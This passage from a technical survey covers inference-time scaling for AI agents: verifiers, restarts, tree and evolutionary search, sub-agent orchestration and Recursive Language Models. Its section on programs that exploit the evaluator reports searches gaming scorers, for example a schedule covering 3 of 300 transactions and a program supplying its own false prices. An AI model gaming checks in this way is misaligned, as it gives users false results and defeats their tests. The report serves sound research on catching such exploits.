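Two recent methods try to improve the verifier for agents that answer questions by searching the web. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model split a question into the separate conditions that a correct answer must meet. For each proposed answer, the model looks for evidence on each condition and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. An answer's score is the share of supported conditions, and the search ends early if an answer meets them all. With four attempts per question, this raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 59.2% to 67.4% and Gemini-3-flash's from 71.3% to 76.9%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, GPT-5-mini rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. Majority voting's accuracy barely changed with more attempts, because the right answer was often rare among many plausible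 wrong ones.

With only four attempts, however, much of the gain comes from having several attempts and choosing among them by any reasonable score. When GPT-5-mini's answers were chosen by the confidence it stated, it scored 65.8%, only 1.6 points less than with the finer checks. When the pool contained a right answer, the finer checks found it 90.7% of the time, and stated confidence found it 88.5% of the time. The finer checks' advantage grew with larger pools, where the other methods levelled off or improved slowly.

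Zhao, Chen and colleagues also showed that accepting too much lowers accuracy. When they counted a condition as met despite having no evidence either way, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus with four attempts fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, one point above its accuracy with a single attempt.

The other method is a trained scorer. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) train a small network to rank finished attempts by the searches and documents behind each answer. The network links attempts that opened the same document, so evidence found in one can count for or against another. With 16 attempts per question on three benchmarks of long web searches, it reached 78.6% accuracy, against 75.5% for majority voting. On simpler questions, ranking 8 attempts this way came within 0.4 percentage points of a vote over 64, though the network first needs training on attempts already marked right or wrong.

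Both methods raise the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe but do not remove it. On BrowseComp-Plus, results with the finer checks were still improving at 16 attempts, so the ceiling there is above 70%.

### Another attempt, a revision or a longer run

Money for a second attempt could instead pay the agent to revise its first. Let r be the chance that revision repairs a wrong answer and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

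(1 − p) × r − p × d,

which is positive only when p is below r ÷ (r + d). If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it adds 7.5 points for a model that is right half the time and subtracts 2.5 points for one that is right 90% of the time. An exact verifier removes the second term, because the user can keep the original whenever the revision is worse. Revision then adds (1 − p) × r, and a fresh attempt adds (1 − p) × p. Revising is better when r is greater than p, meaning that the agent is more likely to fix a failed attempt than to succeed from scratch.

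Their experiment compares these options on 350 tasks, with output limits of one, two and four times the allowance for a single answer. On mathematics, under the fourfold limit, generating three answers and selecting one raised the average by 4.0 points. Critique and revision, which only two of the five models could run under that limit, raised it by 0.8. On programming, revision made one result worse and changed no others. On 160 tasks involving everyday apps, pausing every two steps for a self-review cut one model's successes from 78 to 55.

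That last domain isn't a fair test of parallel attempts. An agent can't undo its actions in the apps, so the experimenters had the models draft several plans and carry out one. Average accuracy fell by more than four points, but two of the models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice. Their failures show that the procedure was fragile, but not much about whether comparing plans helps.

For long runs, the choice is between one long session and several short ones. *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon* (Mang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a long session achieves more than repeated sampling. If two contestants are equally skilled and one makes twice as many independent attempts, that contestant wins two times out of three, because each attempt is equally likely to be the best. So if an agent's best result after 20 hours beats its best result after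 10 hours less than two-thirds of the time, the agent is learning too little from its earlier work to justify the long session. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 five 24-hour runs each on a two-week programming contest from 2022. Both agents improved quickly for a few hours but had fallen below the two-thirds rate by the end, while the best human contestants kept improving for days. The study covers only one contest, with five runs per agent, and the researchers chose the humans by their final placing, which favours people who improved late.

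The full study, *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026), covers coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. According to the summary in *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents improve faster than independent sampling at first but more slowly later, so several shorter sessions can beat one long session on the same budget. This fits the result on the machine-learning task described earlier, where two 6-hour attempts beat one 12-hour attempt. Assuming normally distributed scores, Wang and colleagues estimate that the 12-hour attempt would have had to raise the average score by about 3.4 points to be worthwhile, roughly five times its actual gain.

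In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the better of two half-length runs did not beat one full-length run on any task. The full-length run scored 13 points higher on training a model and 7 or 8 points higher on designing a building and an aircraft, and it tied on page layout and a gap-filling task.

These results can be compatible, because whether one long run beats several short ones depends on when runs tend to succeed. Suppose 30% of runs succeed within three hours. At least one of two such runs will succeed 51% of the time, so a single six-hour run is better only if it succeeds more often than that. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) shows that no restart schedule is best in general. Restarting helps if the chance of success per hour falls as a run goes on. But if the task takes at least four hours, every three-hour run will fail, while a longer one may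 succeed.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, provides some evidence from two agent evaluations that the number of tokens a single run needs to succeed varies relatively little for any one task. Cutting a run to half the length it needs may therefore remove almost all of its chance of success. Adding independent runs raises coverage more gradually. When each has a small chance of success, going from 10% to 90% coverage takes about 22 times as many runs.

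Another option is to let each attempt run until the agent stops, then start a new one. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, and on FrontierSWE, 77% ended before the deadline. Starting a new run whenever the agent stopped added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same time limit. At equal working time, this matched the best advance split of the budget on AutoLab and beat it by 9.6 points on FrontierSWE. Taking time from a run that was still working and giving it to a new one lowered scores by 5.8 and 5.1 points respectively. Restarting after a long period without improvement did no better than simpler rules, because a run that has stalled far below the usual score often improves a lot later.

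Each new attempt needs to start with an empty conversation history. In a run described by Zhang and colleagues, agents working on a graphics-chip program used a billion tokens but made their last improvement at 231 million. The harness kept restarting the agents in conversations where they had already declared the work finished, and they used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

### A rule for choosing

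If a failed attempt can't be discarded, the agent gets only one attempt, and the money is better spent on a stronger model. Otherwise, the builder should run a pilot of perhaps ten full-length attempts on each of a few dozen tasks, check some of the accepted results by hand, and note when the first success came. The pilot gives rough values for p and f and shows how much p varies between tasks.

With an exact check, a system should keep making attempts until one passes or until the expected cost of a success, which rises with every failure, exceeds what the solution is worth. With ordinary tests, a passing attempt is correct with probability p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f), where p is the chance that an attempt is correct, f is the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and correct attempts are assumed always to pass. If this probability is too low to rely on for the hardest tasks that matter, the tests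 should be improved before more attempts are made. Short answers can be chosen by a vote among at least three attempts, since two that disagree would tie, provided the right answer was usually the most common one in the pilot. For anything else, the model should check each requirement separately, and the system should return the first attempt if the checking fails.

A reasonable default is to let each attempt run until the agent stops, start the next from an empty history, and keep the best result from all the attempts. In the replays by Zheng and colleagues, returning the last result instead of the best lost about 8 points. Shorter attempts make sense only if most successes in the pilot came early. Revising a failed attempt makes sense only if revision repaired failures in the pilot more often than new attempts succeeded.

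Choosing among several attempts can also be compared with asking a better model once. In the mathematics test by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote three answers, chose one, and solved 52 of 60 problems at about 18 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered once and solved 57 at about 10 cents each. At off-peak prices, DeepSeek's cost fell to about 9 cents each, slightly less than Opus's.

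## Search in which later attempts build on earlier ones

Ten agents that work on the calendar bug independently may all correct the first copy of the leap-year rule and overlook the second. A guided search instead uses the scores of earlier attempts to decide where the next attempt starts. Tree search does this for the steps of an agent's work, and evolutionary search does it for whole programs.

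### Tree search over an agent's actions

The possible courses of an agent's work form a tree. The root is the untouched library, each branch is an action such as an edit or a test run, and each node is the state that results, meaning the files as they then stand and what the agent has read so far. An ordinary agent follows a single path. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go-playing programs made famous, explores many paths by repeating four steps:

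1. Starting at the root, follow the most promising branch at each node until reaching a node with room for a new branch.
2. Ask the model for an action there and carry it out.
3. Score the resulting state by how likely it seems to lead to a solution.
4. Pass the score back up the path, updating the average score and the number of visits for every branch on it.

Bad scores lower a branch's average, so a later round takes a different branch. The harness then restores the files to their state at the node where that branch begins.

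The usual selection rule takes the branch with the highest value of

V + C × √(ln N ÷ n),

where V is the branch's average score, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to the node it starts from, and C is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, so a higher C means more exploration.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, C is 1.41, and the search has passed through the root ten times. Eight visits went to a branch that starts by editing the leap-year rule, with an average score of 0.6. Two went to a branch that starts by looking for other copies of the rule, with an average of 0.3. The values are

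- editing: 0.6 + 1.41 × √(2.30 ÷ 8) = 1.36
- looking for copies: 0.3 + 1.41 × √(2.30 ÷ 2) = 1.81

The search therefore looks for copies, even though that branch has the lower average. If the new state scores 0, the branch's value falls to 1.46, still above 1.37 for editing. After a second zero it falls to 1.26, below the 1.39 for editing, and the search goes back to editing. The constant C has to suit the scale of the scores. If they ran from −100 to 100, the same C would add only a point or two, and the search would hardly explore.

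Tree of Thoughts (2023) applied the idea to written reasoning by having the model propose several next steps and judge them itself. Language Agent Tree Search, from the same year, extended it to agents that use tools. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, October 2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to software repair. Its selection formula also favours nodes near the root, so the search spreads out early. A model scores each state and explains the score in words, which the agent sees when the search returns to an earlier node. Without this explanation, the agent often took almost the same action again. After at most 100 rounds of search, copies of the model debate up to five finished patches and pick one. When a correct patch was among them, the debate picked it 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the state scores alone.

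On 300 real bugs, the share solved rose from 17.3% to 22.3% on average across five models. For GPT-4o, the strongest, it rose from 25.7% to 31.0%. The published 23% improvement comes from dividing each gain by the new score; dividing by the old score gives an average of about 30%. However, the baseline was a single run of the same agent, not several independent runs followed by the same debate. The result therefore shows that a much larger budget helped these now outdated models, but it doesn't show that the tree caused the improvement.

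Tree search also needs to return to earlier states. Antoniades and colleagues keep the code in the version-control system git, so each node points to a saved version, and they reset the test environment before each run. A sent email can't be undone, so exploring ten branches might mean sending ten emails. The harness could search in a simulated mailbox instead, but the results would be only as good as the simulation. It could also start over and replay the earlier actions, but this takes more compute and fails if, for example, a website has changed.

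### Evolutionary search over programs

Evolutionary search suits tasks where software can score every candidate, such as packing circles into a square. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and the system keeps a store of scored programs. In each round, the system picks a parent from the store, usually one with a high score. It shows the model this parent and often a few other stored programs, and asks for a change. The evaluator runs and scores the changed program, and the system stores the program with its score if the program is valid.

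If the system always picked the best program, the store would soon fill with near copies, and the search could get stuck on a program that no small change improves. One remedy is to split the store into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Another, MAP-Elites, groups programs by some trait and keeps the best in each group, so an unusual program can survive even if programs in other groups score higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits.

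*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a DeepMind system that evolved programs in separate populations called islands. It regularly emptied the worse half of its islands and restarted each from a copy of a top program on a surviving island. Its best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension. The researchers wrote a simple program that adds points in order of priority, and FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities. The search took on the order of a million samples from a fast model that was not especially strong.

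*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents the system of that name as the successor to FunSearch. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples. It uses stronger models, gives them more context and feedback, and can change whole files of several hundred lines, where FunSearch changed a function of 10 to 20 lines. For many mathematical problems, it evolves a search program rather than the solution itself or a program that writes the solution down. The search program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. A single compute-heavy call to the model can thus start millions of trials that each need little compute.

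AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from an algorithm that Volker Strassen published 56 years earlier. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Another rule, for splitting up matrix multiplications, sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23% and cut total training time by 1%.

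Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, extended the mathematical work to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve did best on problems that the right combination of standard ideas could solve, and the researchers doubt that it suits problems that need a deep new insight. Human advice mattered a lot. On a problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then found several constructions of that size.

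The human contribution is clearest in an August 2026 result on matrix multiplication. For large n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and the exact value of ω is unknown. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers' own optimisation method accounted for about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then refined that method, which produced the rest.

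Open-source systems now use the same loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. With matched budgets, it beats two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine. The loop can also evolve an agent's harness instead of a program.

### Removing evolution or the stronger model

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing them one at a time. To remove evolution, they had the models repeatedly try to improve the same starting program without seeing the results of earlier attempts. This did clearly worse with the same compute budget, on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On matrix multiplication, a small model alone also did worse than a mix of a small and a large model.

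A cheap model can be enough for easier problems. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on a problem about bounding an integral. The cheap one needed about twice as many calls, but its tokens cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the published bound for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than mixed ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

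A builder can also switch models during the search. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) reports that most of the improvement comes early, and proposes passing the store of programs between cheap and strong models. This gave the highest average score in 11 of 12 combinations of benchmark and budget.

### What building on earlier attempts adds

Suppose a good program needs five changes to the starting program, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of proposing each. An independent attempt gets all five right about once in 100,000 tries. A search that keeps each successful change needs about ten proposals per change, or 50 in total. This is cheaper, and it also lets a user who can't afford 100,000 attempts find a program they would otherwise probably miss. If the program needs only one change, both methods take about ten tries, so the search has no advantage. AlphaEvolve's algorithm for finding ways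 to multiply matrices took 15 successive changes, which makes it more like the five-change case.

Each guided attempt also uses more tokens. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent attempt, because the prompt also contains the parent and other stored programs. Studies in which both methods generate the same number of programs therefore let evolution use about six times as many tokens.

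With equal token budgets, and after the researchers removed programs that exploited the scorer, evolution's lead over independent sampling was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, and in one of those 12 independent sampling was slightly ahead. The other three, with leads of 23% to 28%, were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that on this task, editing a good program keeps producing improvements for a long time, which fits the calculation above.

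On circle packing, evolution led independent sampling by only 1% to 4%, but more sampling would probably not have closed the gap, because the last doubling tested brought no improvement. A 1% lead may matter little to someone who wants a decent packing, though a new record may beat the old one by no more than that.

Other comparisons are less informative because they don't equalise compute. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), on programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, finds that evolution kept improving over 64 proposals while prompting alone gained little after the first few. The comparison equalises the number of programs but not the number of tokens. Many studies include no such comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems for recommendation and ranking, which found that none had been tested against random search with the same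 budget.

### Revision without a store

Evolution involves revising a program based on its results and keeping a store of many programs. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) separated these two parts in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*. They gave each of several methods 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about $4) per problem on 40 optimisation problems from programming contests. The methods could use the results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. The ShinkaEvolve in the table is the researchers' own adaptation, and they designed FlashEvolve for the study.

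| Method | What it does | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | writes every program from scratch | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | evolves a store of programs | 27 | 1402 |
| AIDE | grows a tree, extending the best program | 47 | 1429 |
| Sequential refinement | revises in one long chain | 36 | 1458 |
| FlashEvolve | revises in short attempts, most of which start from the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |
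| Independent refinement | revises for six turns, then starts again from nothing | 54 | 1560 |

The two best methods revise in short attempts, and the difference between their scores is within the noise. Both did clearly better than best-of-N and ShinkaEvolve. In ShinkaEvolve, stored programs other than the parent filled almost half of each prompt, so the token budget ran out after 27 programs. Token use was not its only problem, because in a batch with 50 public cases, it tested 47 programs with twice the tokens and still scored 108 points less than FlashEvolve did on the original budget.

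Xu and colleagues tested a more elaborate tree search, AB-MCTS, which decides at every node whether to write a new program or revise an existing one. It didn't help either, scoring no better than independent refinement. It used about 40% of its nodes for new programs, and its tree stayed very shallow.

The advantage of revision over best-of-N is less certain elsewhere. With GPT-5.2, independent refinement led by 78 points, but with Gemini 3 Flash all the methods were within 42 points. On another set of 36 problems and on ten recent contests, FlashEvolve's leads over best-of-N were too small to distinguish from chance. These results also don't rule out that a store helps in longer searches. ShinkaEvolve gained another 54 points when its budget doubled, and AlphaEvolve's runs use thousands of programs rather than dozens. But a builder with a few dollars per problem should try short rounds of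 revision and fresh starts first.

With a larger budget, the builder must decide how many separate searches to run and how long each should last. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the best split depends on the task, the method and the total budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single search was the best with 40. A builder who compares methods at only one setting can therefore choose the wrong one.

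### When guidance doesn't help

The calculation with five changes assumes that the evaluator rewards each of them. If the score rises only when all five are in place, the search has no basis for choosing which programs to keep, so it does no better than independent attempts and uses more compute per attempt. Georgiev and colleagues faced this difficulty when arranging cylinders so that each touches all the others. A count of touching pairs would not rise when two cylinders moved closer together without touching. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and better results.

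Intermediate scores can also misdirect the search. The scoring model in SWE-Search at first gave low marks to agents that had correctly located the faulty file, because it misinterpreted the purpose of search steps. Giving it separate instructions for judging searches, plans and edits helped. FlashEvolve had a similar problem on one contest task, where it scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In all nine, every attempt that built on the best program so far started from a program that passed no public test cases. When the researchers restricted the search to building on programs that passed at least one case, two of three runs produced a valid program.

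A search can also stop producing new solutions. *Inference-Time Scaling of Software Agents Via Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2025) attributes the levelling-off of its tree search to the limited number of different solutions that models can produce, even with feedback. Islands and MAP-Elites only preserve existing variety. To get more, *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks the model for several distinct programs in a single reply, which also means that a long prompt is processed once for all of them. Independent refinement gets variety by discarding everything after six turns.

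Slow evaluators limit guided search more than they limit independent sampling. If one evaluation takes an hour, 200 successive changes take more than eight days, while 200 independent programs can run at the same time. AlphaEvolve can handle evaluations that take about 100 compute-hours, but only by spreading each over many machines. It can also give new programs a few easy tests first and drop the ones that do badly. Running many proposals at once helps less, because they can't build on one another's results. In tests by Georgiev and colleagues, 20 parallel threads beat the previous record much sooner than two, but needed more model calls in total.

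### Programs that exploit the evaluator

A search raises whatever the evaluator measures, which may not be what the user wants. One task in the study by Oved and colleagues was to schedule 300 database transactions for high throughput. The best evolved program scored five times as high as the best independent sample because it scheduled only 3 of the transactions and the scorer accepted the incomplete schedule. When the researchers re-ran the programs and counted only those that placed every transaction, the method that had found the exploit led by 2%.

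Independent attempts can find such an exploit too, but evolutionary search also spreads it, because high-scoring programs become parents. In the worst search on this task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. The formula from the previous section is too optimistic for guided search because it uses a fixed fraction of wrong attempts that pass, and that fraction grows once the search has found an exploit.

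Georgiev and colleagues saw similar behaviour in mathematics. Some of their problems required a function that is never negative, but the evaluator checked this at only a finite number of points, so a program could score well with a function that dipped below zero between them. Finding such gaps in advance takes a lot of work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

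Test cases kept out of the search reveal programs that work well only on the inputs used for scoring. AlphaEvolve evolved its rule for splitting matrix multiplications on half of the matrix shapes that engineers used, and the researchers tested the rule on the other half. They tested the job-scheduling rule on recent workloads that were not used in the search, and measurements after its introduction confirmed the gain. A search also needs enough test cases to choose a good program. When Xu and colleagues used 5 public cases instead of 50 to choose which program to submit, each method scored 10 to 35 points lower on the hidden cases.

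But held-out inputs don't expose a fault in the scoring rule. A program that schedules 3 of 300 transactions would score just as well on 300 new ones. Catching it takes a separate check of what the user wants, which here is a complete schedule. Even a check like this can miss an exploit. On a task about sending data between cloud regions at low cost, some programs delivered all the data but supplied their own false prices, which the simulator used to calculate the bill. Re-running them gave the same false result, and the researchers found the exploit only by comparing the programs' price data with the network they had been given.

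## Dividing a task among sub-agents

Best-of-N and guided search give every agent the whole task. That fails when the task doesn't fit in one context window, and it wastes time when parts of the work could run in parallel. Suppose the calendar library has 400 files, and its owner wants every date rule checked after the leap-year bug. A single agent would fill its context window long before it reached the last file. An orchestrator can start eight sub-agents, give each one 50 files and combine what they find.

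### Splitting, briefing and combining

The orchestrator first has to decide whether the parts are independent, meaning that no part needs another's result and no two parts change the same thing. Sub-agents can search separate folders for faulty rules independently, but their repairs may conflict. For example, if one sub-agent renames the leap-year function while another adds a call to the old name, each patch works alone but the two fail together. It is safer to divide the reading among sub-agents and leave the editing to one agent. If one part needs another's result, the two have to run in order, so dividing them saves context but no time.

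Next, the orchestrator writes a brief for each sub-agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anything the user told the orchestrator reaches the sub-agent only if the brief repeats it. "Check the date rules in folder 3" is a poor brief. A better one would explain that folder 3 holds the import and export code and ask for every place that computes leap years, month lengths or weekdays. It would also forbid edits and require a file name, a line number and a date that produces a wrong result.

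The output format also keeps the orchestrator's context window from filling up. If eight sub-agents each read 150,000 tokens and passed everything on, the orchestrator would receive 1.2 million tokens, compared with 8,000 if each returned a 1,000-token list. However, each sub-agent decides what to leave out without knowing what the others found. For long outputs such as code, Anthropic suggests that sub-agents save their work to files and return only a reference, so that nothing is lost when they report back.

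Finally, the orchestrator checks the parts and combines them. Checking matters more as the number of parts grows. If a result needs ten parts to be right, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the whole is right only about 60% of the time. Under the brief above, the sub-agent must report a date that produces a wrong result, so that the orchestrator can run that date through the library and drop any false alarm. Parts that pass their own checks can still conflict, so the orchestrator has to rerun the full test suite after merging each change.

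### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic uses this design in Claude's research feature, which it described in 2025. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the harness cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five sub-agents at once. Each runs its own searches, judges the results and reports back. The lead agent combines the findings and either starts more sub-agents or finishes the report. A separate agent adds the citations.

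The design suits questions that split into many similar lookups. One test task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by giving sub-agents different parts of the job, while a single agent failed after searching slowly, one step at a time. On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%.

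It also used far more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic reports no comparison in which the single agent had the same token budget, so the 90.2% doesn't show that dividing the work was the best way to use the extra tokens.

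Early versions of the lead agent were bad at judging how much effort a question needed, and sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple one. Anthropic added rules to the prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents only for complex research.

Running sub-agents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But the lead agent waits for a whole batch to finish before it continues. If each of five sub-agents has a 10% chance of getting stuck on a slow search, the batch is slow 41% of the time. The lead agent also can't redirect a sub-agent while it is running.

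### Recursive Language Models

Anthropic's lead agent writes out every brief, which is practical for ten sub-agents but not for a thousand. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, have the model write a program that starts them instead. A Recursive Language Model (RLM) is an ordinary model in a harness that also keeps the user's prompt out of the context window. It works in four steps:

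1. The harness stores the prompt, however long, as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The model writes code to inspect the text, for example by printing a few lines or searching for a word. The harness shortens the printout so that it can't flood the window.
3. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a language model on each, often in a loop. The answers go into new variables.
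4. The model combines the answers, with more code or another call, and stores the result in a variable that the harness returns to the user.

Suppose the prompt contains 3,000 questions and the user wants to know which kind is most common. The model can write a loop that sends a sub-agent 100 questions at a time to label, then count the labels in Python. This takes 30 calls, and only the counts enter the main model's context. If the user asks for all pairs of questions with certain labels, the program can check the stored labels for all of the about 4.5 million pairs without any further calls.

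The maximum recursion depth determines what the model can call. At depth 0 the model has the stored prompt and the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call plain models. At depth 2 or more the models it calls are also RLMs, with their own sessions.

The table shows scores with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls, followed by the average cost per task. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about a code repository. BrowseComp-Plus supplies 1,000 documents with each question. OOLONG requires labelling and counting nearly every line of a text, and OOLONG-Pairs has questions about pairs of lines. "Text in a file" refers to the OpenCode harness, whose costs are unknown.

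| Method | CodeQA (up to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
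| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the context window. The depth-0 RLM, which makes no calls to other models, already gets this gain, and OpenCode does slightly better than the depth-1 RLM when its text is in a file. Calls to other models matter on the two OOLONG tasks, where solving the task depends on what each line means. Without those calls, the model guesses the labels using keyword rules.

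An RLM run costs less on average than reading all the BrowseComp-Plus documents once with GPT-5-mini, which would cost $1.50 to $2.75, because the RLM searches first and reads selectively. But costs vary widely. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the mean is $1.10 and the standard deviation is $3.25. The median RLM run costs less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs where the RLM has difficulty finding an answer raise the average.

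An RLM can also divide a long chain of reasoning. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems made of interlinked subproblems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess problems but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics. When Zhang, Kraska and Khattab added hints on how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. Some of these gains probably come from being able to run code, but the effect of the hints shows that performance also depends heavily on how the problems are divided.

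### When deeper recursion hurts

GPT-5 scored higher on OOLONG-Pairs with greater depth, though that test has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder, the other model in the study, mostly scored lower. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, and it improved only on BrowseComp-Plus. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and at greater depth the models it called made the same errors in their own sessions. It also needed an extra line in its prompt to stop it from making thousands of calls for basic tasks.

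Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. When they read a long text directly, both models always found the phrase hidden in it. As an RLM, DeepSeek found it 85% of the time at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. Its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds with direct reading to 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. On OOLONG, Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% with direct reading to 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2.

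Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions. DeepSeek's OOLONG score fell from 42.1% at depth 1 to 33.7% at depth 2, a difference of fewer than two questions, so chance could explain it. The drop on the hidden phrase, from 20 right answers to 14, is harder to attribute to chance. The study's best result for RLMs was DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG at depth 1, but the RLM may have improved only the format, because DeepSeek had found the answers when reading directly and written them in the wrong format. The OOLONG texts were also at most 65,536 tokens long, so both models could read them whole and dividing them was of little use.

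Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) questioned whether the calls help even at depth 1. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, they found that allowing calls lowered GPT-5's CodeQA score from 65.2 to 59.5 and raised Qwen3-Coder's from 53.8 to 59.8. The original study had found the opposite for both models. Such reversals are unsurprising because CodeQA has 50 questions, which gives a score near 60% a standard error of about 7 points. On OOLONG, calls helped both models in both studies.

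Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of an RLM's performance. Their alternative runs eight programs, keeps those that reach the most common answer, and picks one by its stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. It beat the plain RLM by up to 22.6 points. This is best-of-N with a better selection rule. The researchers held elapsed time equal, but eight programs presumably use several times as many tokens as one. They also found that RLMs often did worse than the model alone on texts that fit in its context window.

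A builder should therefore let the model read a text directly if it fits comfortably in the context window and the task is a simple lookup. For longer texts, storing the text outside the window helps most, and one level of sub-agent calls also helps when nearly every line needs interpreting. Deeper recursion is worth testing only with a model that writes reliable code.

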